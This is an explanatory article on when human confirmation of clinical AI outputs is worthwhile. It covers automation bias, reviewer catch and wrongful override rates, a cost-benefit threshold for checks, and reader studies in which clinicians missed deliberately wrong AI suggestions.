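# Human confirmation of clinical AI decisions: when it is needed, what explanations add, and whether it catches errors

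## What does it mean for a person to confirm an AI decision?

Human confirmation means that a person must accept, change or reject an AI system's output before the output takes effect. For example, suppose an AI system labels a recording of heart sounds "normal". A doctor, who is the reviewer, plays the same recording and sees the label. The patient goes home if the doctor accepts the label, and has an ultrasound scan of the heart if the doctor rejects it.

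Clinicians now review many kinds of AI output, from suspected tumours on a radiograph to draft messages to patients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the clinician's role is shifting "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", with the clinician as the "final filter". It adds that this relies on people reviewing AI output well and consistently, which they do not always do.

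The reviewer usually has the AI's output and the underlying evidence, and sometimes an explanation, which is anything else the system displays to indicate why it produced that output. The explanation may be a heat map that colours the regions of a head scan that counted most towards a warning of bleeding, or a written rationale that gives grounds for a proposed diagnosis in a few sentences.

### Three arrangements of oversight

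A person can approve each output before it takes effect, or watch a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong. The system can also act without anyone looking at the individual case.

Much of the literature calls approval "human-in-the-loop" and monitoring "human-on-the-loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives examples of both from clinical trials. A researcher who checks the AI's selection of trial participants is in the loop. A researcher is on the loop when the system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on only those it cannot handle. The paper also uses "human-in-command" for final authority over a system, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the AI's safety predictions, which is also confirmation. Since the labels overlap, a more dependable test is whether the AI's output takes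 effect if the person does nothing. It does under monitoring but not under confirmation.

The American Medical Association (AMA) draws a similar line in *CPT Appendix S* (revised May 2026), the taxonomy of AI services that accompanies its codes for medical procedures. At Level I, a physician must implement or reject the software's recommendation. At Level II, the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. The AMA classes all three levels as "autonomous", so a product described that way may or may not require a doctor's approval.

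Some AI systems already work without a specialist checking each case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a trial of a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In 900 people with diabetes, the system met the targets agreed for US regulatory purposes without a specialist rereading the images at the point of care.

A single service can also move from one arrangement to another. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, describes a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses an AI system to handle renewals for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Under the plan state officials set out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a physician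 at first approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If that goes safely, clinicians will review renewals soon after the system issues them, and later they will review only random samples. Only the first phase is human confirmation, because in the later phases a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a clinician disagrees.

A person can be required to approve an AI decision without being able to oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to take it. A radiologist who has no time to open the scan lacks that understanding, and a nurse whose software offers no way to reject a recommendation lacks that control. Both would still be responsible for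 the decision, and Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design of this kind creates an illusion of human control.

### How reviewers go wrong

A reviewer who follows wrong advice makes a commission error. For example, the heart-sound system labels a healthy heart "abnormal" and the doctor orders a scan, even though the doctor could have heard that the heart was healthy. A reviewer who misses a problem because the system didn't flag it makes an omission error, such as missing a murmur that the system should have flagged. The doctor can also make the opposite mistake by distrusting a correct label and replacing it with a wrong one.

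Commission and omission errors are the two signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpits", which present flight information on electronic displays, and applied the term to the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of carefully looking for information themselves.

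In an experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks, including watching gauges and pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong directions on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

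Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed its wrong directions an average of 3.92 times out of six. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. They relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain their errors very well.

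The laboratory participants were students, not pilots or doctors, but experience seems to offer limited protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the related problem of complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The review found it in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

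All three failures appear in one medical experiment. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every scenario contained one prescribing error. In some scenarios the software gave a correct alert, in some it gave no alerts and the students knew this, and in some it missed the error and gave a false alert about a safe drug. The students had an on-screen drug reference and were told to check every alert against it.

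Without alert software, the students missed the genuine error in 49.1% of scenarios. When they had the software but it failed to flag the error, they missed it in 77.8%. False alarms led them to withhold the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. Correct alerts cut missed errors to 8.3%, all of them cases where a student overrode the warning. Because the participants were students and each scenario contained a planted error, these percentages are poor estimates of error rates on a ward. The comparison with unaided prescribing is more informative, because it shows that the same people checked less well when they believed the software was checking too.

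### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

How often a reviewer sees a wrong output depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. The base rate is the share of people tested who have the condition.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told physicians in a heart-sound experiment that the AI had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 89%. Suppose such a system examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal heart sound.

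| | Heart sound abnormal | Heart sound normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label "abnormal" | 97 | 99 | 196 |
| AI label "normal" | 3 | 801 | 804 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system is wrong 102 times, and 99 of those mistakes are false alarms. About half of its "abnormal" labels are wrong, so a doctor who checks them will soon learn to expect mistakes. Only 3 of the 804 "normal" labels are wrong, so the doctor would check about 268 of them, on average, for each mistake.

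A lower base rate widens this gap. If 1% of patients have an abnormal sound, the same system raises about eleven false alarms for every true one, and about one in 2,900 "normal" labels is wrong. Base rates this low are common in screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that Sánchez reviews, standard reading by two radiologists found cancer in 5.0 women per 1,000.

### Catch rate and wrongful override rate

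Sensitivity and specificity measure the AI system, while two other rates measure the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. In the prescribing experiment, the students' catch rate was 35.7% for false alarms, where they prescribed the safe drug despite the alarm, and 22.2% for real errors that the software missed.

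Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answer in each case, but hospitals often have a record only of how often the reviewer agreed with the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription in the pilot's first five months. The remaining 9% could be errors that the physicians caught, sound recommendations that they wrongly overrode, or a mixture. The 91% could also include errors that nobody noticed.

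Agreement nonetheless serves as a test of safety. A second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, must show more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests, as the state explains in *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. A mediocre system could pass that test if the physician approved everything without reading it, as could an excellent system with an attentive physician.

### Two standards of success

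Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. A person and an AI can meet either standard without meeting the other.

In an invented example, a doctor working without AI labels 800 of 1,000 heart sounds correctly. When reviewing an AI's labels, the same doctor catches 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides 10% of the correct ones. The AI at first labels 900 of 1,000 sounds correctly, but a fault later cuts that to 600.

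| | AI working well | AI with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone: correct labels | 900 | 600 |
| Doctor alone: correct labels | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong labels that the doctor corrects | 40 | 160 |
| Correct labels that the doctor spoils | 90 | 60 |
| Doctor and AI together: correct labels | 850 | 700 |
| Better than the AI alone? | No | Yes |
| No worse than the doctor alone? | Yes | No |

While the system works well, the doctor spoils more labels than they correct, and the hospital would get more right answers by leaving the AI alone. After the fault, the doctor rescues 100 cases on balance but still accepts so many wrong labels that the patients would have been better off with no AI at all. The doctor's two rates are identical in both columns. Only the accuracy of the AI has changed, and with it the verdict on the oversight. Schlicker and colleagues observed both patterns in their heart-sound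 experiment. (Counting correct labels also treats a missed murmur and an unnecessary scan as equally bad, which few doctors would accept.)

Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, which they call synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Synergy is hard to reach. In a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reports, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could consult the model but did not have to accept or reject its answers, so the trial is only a parallel to confirmation.

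The right standard depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If it would let the AI act alone, the reviewer has to improve on the AI. If it would not use AI, clinicians working with AI should be compared with unaided clinicians, which is the only comparison many trials make. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading found 73.8%, both with a specificity of 98.5%. That is a clear success compared with unaided reading, but the trial had no group whose scans the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

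## When is a human check worth its cost?

The doctor in the heart-sound example corrected 40% of the AI's wrong labels and changed 10% of its correct labels to wrong ones. This doctor's review increased total errors when the AI was wrong 10% of the time and reduced them when it was wrong 40% of the time. The break-even point was an AI error rate of 20%. A hospital can calculate this point for any reviewer if it can estimate how well the reviewer performs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

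The benefits of a human check need to be weighed against its harms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

### The condition, step by step

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that an AI output is wrong |
| d | The catch rate |
| f | The wrongful override rate |
| H | The harm of acting on a wrong output |
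| K | The harm of a wrongful override |
| c | The cost of checking one output, including any delay |

H, K and c need a common unit, such as money, staff time or years of healthy life.

Suppose a hospital acts on every AI output without a human check. If a share p of the outputs is wrong and each wrong output causes harm H, the expected harm per output is p·H.

Now suppose a reviewer checks every output. The reviewer misses some of the wrong ones, which costs p·(1 − d)·H on average, and spoils some of the correct ones, which costs (1 − p)·f·K. Each check also costs c. The check is worth making if these costs add up to less than the harm of acting unchecked:

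p·(1 − d)·H + (1 − p)·f·K + c < p·H

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·H from both sides gives a simpler condition:

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·K + c

A human check is worthwhile when the harm the reviewer prevents is greater than the harm the reviewer causes plus the cost of the review.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a shorter version with a single loss, L, for any error. Review is worthwhile if it lowers the error rate by more than c/L. This is the same condition with H equal to K. The shorter version counts wrongful overrides only as part of the error rate after review, so they are easy to overlook. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or their own abilities too much.

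The cost c varies greatly between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts copying fields out of a document, which takes much less effort to check than to do, with judgement-heavy tasks, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. In a hospital, a nurse can compare a transcribed drug dose with the chart in seconds, but a doctor may have to examine the patient again to confirm a diagnosis.

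### An example with 1,000 outputs

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and 5% of them are wrong. A weaker reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a wrongful override rate of 3%, compared with 70% and 1% for a stronger reviewer.

| | Weaker reviewer | Stronger reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 20 | 35 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 28.5 | 9.5 |
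| Wrong outputs after review | 58.5 | 24.5 |

The weaker reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, even though they leave 97% of the correct outputs alone. There are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so overriding even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors. If wrongly overriding a correct output is as harmful as missing a wrong one, this review would not be worth having even if it were free.

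The stronger reviewer removes a net 25.5 errors per 1,000 checks. If each check takes two minutes, 1,000 checks take about 33 hours, or 78 minutes for each error removed. The review is worthwhile if an error does more harm than losing 78 minutes of the reviewer's time, which most clinical errors probably do.

One kind of mistake is often more harmful than the other. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a study of software that recognises pills, notes that a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error. If a reviewer's mistaken objection only makes a pharmacist look at the bottle again, K is tiny compared with H. Even the weaker reviewer may then be worth having, because the hospital avoids 20 dispensing errors in exchange for about 28 interruptions.

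To compare H with K, a hospital needs an exchange rate between them. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests getting one by asking doctors a question such as how many patients they would send for biopsy, at most, to find one cancer. Here, the question is how many correct outputs they would let a reviewer spoil, at most, to rescue one wrong output. The weaker reviewer spoils about 1.4 for each rescue, so that reviewer's check is worthwhile only if the answer is higher. Doctors will disagree, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation over a range of answers.

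### The reviewer as a diagnostic test

Solving the condition for p gives the lowest error rate at which a check pays:

p > (f·K + c) / (f·K + d·H)

Doctors have used a formula of this kind for decades to decide when to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two.

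The approach carries over if "disease" becomes "wrong output", "test" becomes "reviewer" and "treatment" becomes "changing the output". The catch rate d is then the test's sensitivity, and 1 − f is its specificity. With these substitutions, the testing threshold in Böttcher and Felder (2025), *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, is the formula above. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives both thresholds by setting the expected costs of two policies equal. Böttcher and Felder trace the core of the idea to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes as the gains from correct predictions minus the losses from false ones.

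If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and checks are free, the weaker reviewer is worth having when the AI is wrong between 7% and 62% of the time. For the stronger reviewer, the range is 1.4% to 77%. Any cost of checking narrows both ranges. Below a reviewer's range, the hospital should act on the AI's outputs unchecked. Above it, reversing every output unchecked would be better than having the reviewer check them, but switching the system off would be more sensible.

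Doctors sometimes see patients who are above the upper threshold, too. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that where malaria is endemic and no test is available, fever alone justifies treating a child, because the disease can kill and the treatment is affordable. If a test is available, the doctor should use it only if the result could change the decision.

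*DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, proves that a more accurate test adds no value if the best action is the same whatever the result. Similarly, a reviewer adds no value if the review can't change the decision. If a nurse's software has no button for rejecting a recommendation, both d and f are zero, so the review only adds the cost c, and more training for the nurse would not help.

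### Chow's rule and the fallible reviewer

So far p has been an average over all outputs, but some cases are harder than others. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify a case. This is an early form of deferral, in which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

Under Chow's rule, the system rejects a case, or passes it on, when the expected loss from deciding it exceeds a fixed penalty for rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible labels. If the penalty for rejection is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the system should choose a label when it is more than 80% sure and otherwise reject the case.

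Chow's rule is a special case of the condition for a human check. If the reviewer never errs, d is 100% and f is zero, so the condition simplifies to p > c/H. A fixed rejection cost is reasonable when the reviewer will almost certainly get the case right. It is less reasonable when a tired doctor is looking at an ambiguous scan, because it leaves out the harm from the doctor's own mistakes.

The two rules differ most when an error would be very harmful. As H grows, c/H falls towards zero, so under Chow's rule almost every case goes to a person. With a fallible reviewer and equally harmful mistakes, the threshold never falls below f/(f + d), however large H is. This minimum is 7% for the weaker reviewer and 1.4% for the stronger one. A system that can estimate p for each case could send the weaker reviewer only cases where p is above 7%, but this requires trustworthy estimates and a reviewer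 who does as well on hard cases as on easy ones.

### What higher stakes change

It seems natural to demand human confirmation whenever a decision is grave. To test that intuition, multiply both harms by ten. The cost of a two-minute check now matters a tenth as much as before, and if the stakes keep rising it becomes negligible. But the harm that the reviewer prevents and the harm that the reviewer causes have grown in the same proportion. The condition approaches this limit:

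p/(1 − p) > f·K / (d·H)

When p is 5%, the left side, which is the odds that an output is wrong, is 1 to 19, or about 0.053. If the two harms are equal, the right side is 0.075 for the weaker reviewer and 0.014 for the stronger one. The check therefore passes easily with the stronger reviewer. With the weaker reviewer it fails at any stakes, and it does more harm the graver the decision is.

High stakes therefore justify paying for a good reviewer, but they do not improve a poor one. A reviewer's quality depends on the ratio d/f, which is how many times more often the reviewer changes a wrong output than a correct one. Doctors call this the likelihood ratio of a positive test, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* uses likelihood ratios in the same way, to weight the benefits and harms of treatment. The ratio is about 13 for the weaker reviewer and 70 for the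 stronger one, and it would be 1 for someone who changed outputs at random.

H can also be far larger than K. This helps the weaker reviewer, and it raises the question of how suspicious a reviewer should be. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why a person might catch more errors. The person may be better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, which the paper calls "sensitivity", or may simply be readier to object, which it calls "response bias". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) calls the ability "discriminability", which avoids confusion with the sensitivity of a test.

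The table below keeps the weaker reviewer's discriminability constant and varies only how readily that reviewer objects. It assumes, as simple versions of the theory do, that the reviewer's impressions of wrong and correct outputs follow bell curves of equal width. The last two columns show the net benefit per 1,000 outputs, in multiples of K, before subtracting the cost of checking.

| Readiness to object | Wrongful override rate | Catch rate | Net benefit if H = K | Net benefit if H = 10K |
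|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1% | 24% | +3 | +112 |
| Moderate | 3% | 40% | −9 | +172 |
| Suspicious | 10% | 64% | −63 | +223 |

If acting on a wrong output and overriding a correct one are equally harmful, the weaker reviewer becomes slightly useful by objecting less. If acting on a wrong output is ten times as harmful, suspicion is the better policy. The suspicious reviewer has by far the highest catch rate in both cases, and a reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100% of errors, so a hospital that measured only the catch rate would always prefer suspicion.

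### Delay and reversibility

The patient has to wait while a reviewer checks the AI's decision. In a stroke, brain tissue keeps dying while an artery is blocked, and in sepsis, an uncontrolled response to infection can damage the organs before treatment starts. In either condition, the delay can do more harm than the error the check would have prevented.

Suppose an AI system recommends urgent treatment and the stronger reviewer has to approve it. If all errors are equally harmful, the review removes 25.5 errors per 1,000 patients, which spares the average patient about 2.5% of the harm of one error. If waiting for the review does the average patient more harm than that, patients would be better off without it, even if the review were free. Most of the patients who wait, 950 of every 1,000, are people for whom the AI was right.

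Sometimes the hospital can act first and check afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes asynchronous oversight, in which people periodically review a system's operations through logs or audits. This is not human confirmation, and neither are the later phases of the Utah prescription pilot, but it can be the better choice if the action is reversible.

Let w be the average harm of waiting and h the harm that a wrong action does before the reviewer reverses it. If the reviewer is equally accurate before or after the action, acting first is better when w > p·d·h. With the stronger reviewer, p·d is 3.5%, so acting first is better when w is more than 3.5% of h.

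Under this rule, a stroke service could let the AI page the stroke team at once but still require a doctor to approve a clot-dissolving drug for the same patient. If the AI pages the team by mistake, the team can stand down and little is lost. If the patient wrongly receives the drug and bleeds into the brain, a later review can't undo the harm.

The assumption that earlier and later checks are equally accurate may overrate the later ones. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), someone monitoring completed actions needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Even a reversible action may be impossible to undo in practice if nobody looks at it until the following week.

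### What the condition leaves out

The condition treats d and f as constants, but they depend on the reviewer's circumstances. Suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate from 5% to 1%. If the stronger reviewer's rates stay the same, they now correct 7 outputs per 1,000 and spoil about 10, so the review introduces more errors than it removes. If the reviewer also becomes less watchful because errors are rare, and the catch rate falls to 50%, they correct only 5. In laboratory studies, people change how readily they report a signal when signals become rarer or more common, but they usually adjust too little to get the most decisions right.

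Fatigue has a similar effect. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) compared the first and last four minutes of an online task that required sustained attention. By the end, participants were more reluctant to report a signal and had more lapses of attention. It was unclear whether they also became worse at telling signals from non-signals. If reviewers tire in the same way, they will catch fewer errors late in a shift, though they may also wrongly reject fewer correct outputs.

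Reviewers can also choose how hard to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and can raise the catch rate by spending longer on each one. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and costs ten hours if it escapes. Checking then stops paying once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate lets through the same 0.85% however good the AI is, so a better AI saves time without improving the finished work. (The model has no wrongful overrides, which makes checking look better than it is.)

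In Lijo's model, a worker who trusts the AI too much can lose time overall. If the worker believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value, and the true rate is high enough, the worker saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers checking briefs of nine figures each. Reviewers given a tenth of the true error rate checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment did not test people directly, but it shows how a mistaken belief about p can lower d.

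Workload affects every term that involves the reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents when a promotion leaves them fewer hours per application, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. In the queue model in *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers leave more of the AI's drafts unchecked as their time becomes scarcer, because each check becomes harder to justify. A check that is worthwhile when a radiologist covers one ward may therefore not be worthwhile when the same radiologist covers ten.

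Estimating the harms is no easier. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm. A hospital would make this mistake if it counted a discharge recommendation as wrong only when the patient later collapsed, and then reduced H because most patients sent home wrongly do not collapse. The paper also reports that clinicians have not widely adopted the threshold approach, because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones they act on. People often depart from the expected-value reasoning behind the approach, and some later versions allow for regret. A hospital manager might well regret a death after an unchecked decision more than a death caused by a reviewer, but the condition does not account for this regret.

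The calculation also omits some benefits of review. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that asking physicians for an independent assessment may help preserve their diagnostic skills, even though it takes longer. Preserving those skills could justify some checks that lose money or time in the short term, particularly if the hospital needs doctors who can take over when the AI fails.

Finally, the hospital has to know p, d and f. To show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Estimating d is even harder, because the reviewer has to see enough wrong outputs to measure how many they miss, and a good AI system produces few wrong outputs.

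## Do clinicians notice when AI misreads an image or a signal?

Researchers can directly measure how often clinicians catch AI errors by choosing scans or recordings with known answers and making sure some of the AI's outputs are wrong. In most recent experiments of this kind, clinicians corrected roughly 20% to 60% of the wrong outputs. Those rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the same clinicians would have done without the AI, and only some of the experiments measured that.

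### A system that fails gradually

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues simulated an AI system that breaks down while doctors are using it. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors) each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers set the AI's labels so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and its accompanying picture also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

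Half of the participants saw the AI's label before they answered. The other half had to classify each recording before seeing the label and could then revise their answer. Making reviewers commit to a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing. The unaided answers also served as a baseline.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, while unaided accuracy did not fall significantly. Every label in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of wrong labels caught in that block. Someone who ignored the labels and guessed would have caught about 50%.

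Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who judged each recording before seeing the label were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had 24 people and the block had only ten recordings. Other experiments have tested other forms of the technique.

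Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% reported it when asked about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI, even though those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, and they tentatively suggest that this led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

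The participants did not outperform both the AI alone and unaided participants in any block. In the first block, they scored 81%, below the 90% that the AI would have scored alone. Only one of the ten labels in that block was wrong, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct labels, depending on how many of them caught the error. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than unaided participants.

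Real faults may be subtler than this one, or may be intermittent. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined two faults, so the experiment cannot show which fault caused the poor result.

### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors might also discover that a system is wrong by seeing how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with an invented disease and drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

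In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the labels would seem correct. A physician could tell that the labels were misleading only by comparing treated with untreated patients in each group, and the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

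In the second experiment, 118 other physicians did not have that excuse, because 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The physicians still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could have been sensible given that uncertainty. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by then. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability predicted how they treated the two groups.

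### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Most reader studies set the easier task of spotting a wrong suggestion about the scan on the screen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

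| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced group but still missed over half. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggested grade that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

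Bad advice may not account for the whole drop from about 80% to 20%. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised their scores above their usual level, and the radiologists might have got some of the 12 cases wrong anyway.

This deference may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

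AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a later study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI and again, at least a month later, with it. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed 36% of the altered suggestions that appeared before they had formed a view. When an altered suggestion appeared afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression in 34% of cases. The least experienced pair followed 42% of the altered suggestions that appeared first, and the most experienced pair followed 30%.

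### When the AI misses a cancer

In the mammogram experiments so far, the AI gave a wrong answer, but AI can also err by failing to flag something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose cases that included real mistakes by this system, which had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

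Of the cancers that the system missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47), which is consistent with the idea that the lack of marks made them search less thoroughly. The additional misses with AI are omission errors, and they show up clearly because each reader was compared with their own performance without AI.

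When the AI raised false alarms, by contrast, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did with the AI's three false marks on the screen. The system's low scores for those areas, between 10% and 35%, may have reassured them.

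The catch rate was therefore 39% for both kinds of error, but the AI had nearly halved the readers' performance in one case and nearly doubled it in the other. The catch rate shows how many errors reach the patient. To find out whether the AI caused them, a hospital also needs to know how its clinicians do unaided. (The readers always did the unaided round first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of either change, though hardly changes in opposite directions.)

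### When doctors and AI make the same mistakes

In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI made mistakes in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%).

The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 readings, a catch rate of 22%. In 93 others, their diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. These matches overstate automation bias, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In only 12 had the pathologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Across the whole trial, 477 readings went from wrong to right with AI, and 32 went from right to wrong.

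The 12 are still a large share of the readings in which the AI could have misled a pathologist. At most 39 of the 120 can have been right without AI, so the pathologists gave up at least 31% of their correct diagnoses when the AI disagreed. Some of them might have changed their minds on a second reading anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathology experts, found such reversals about 7% of the time.

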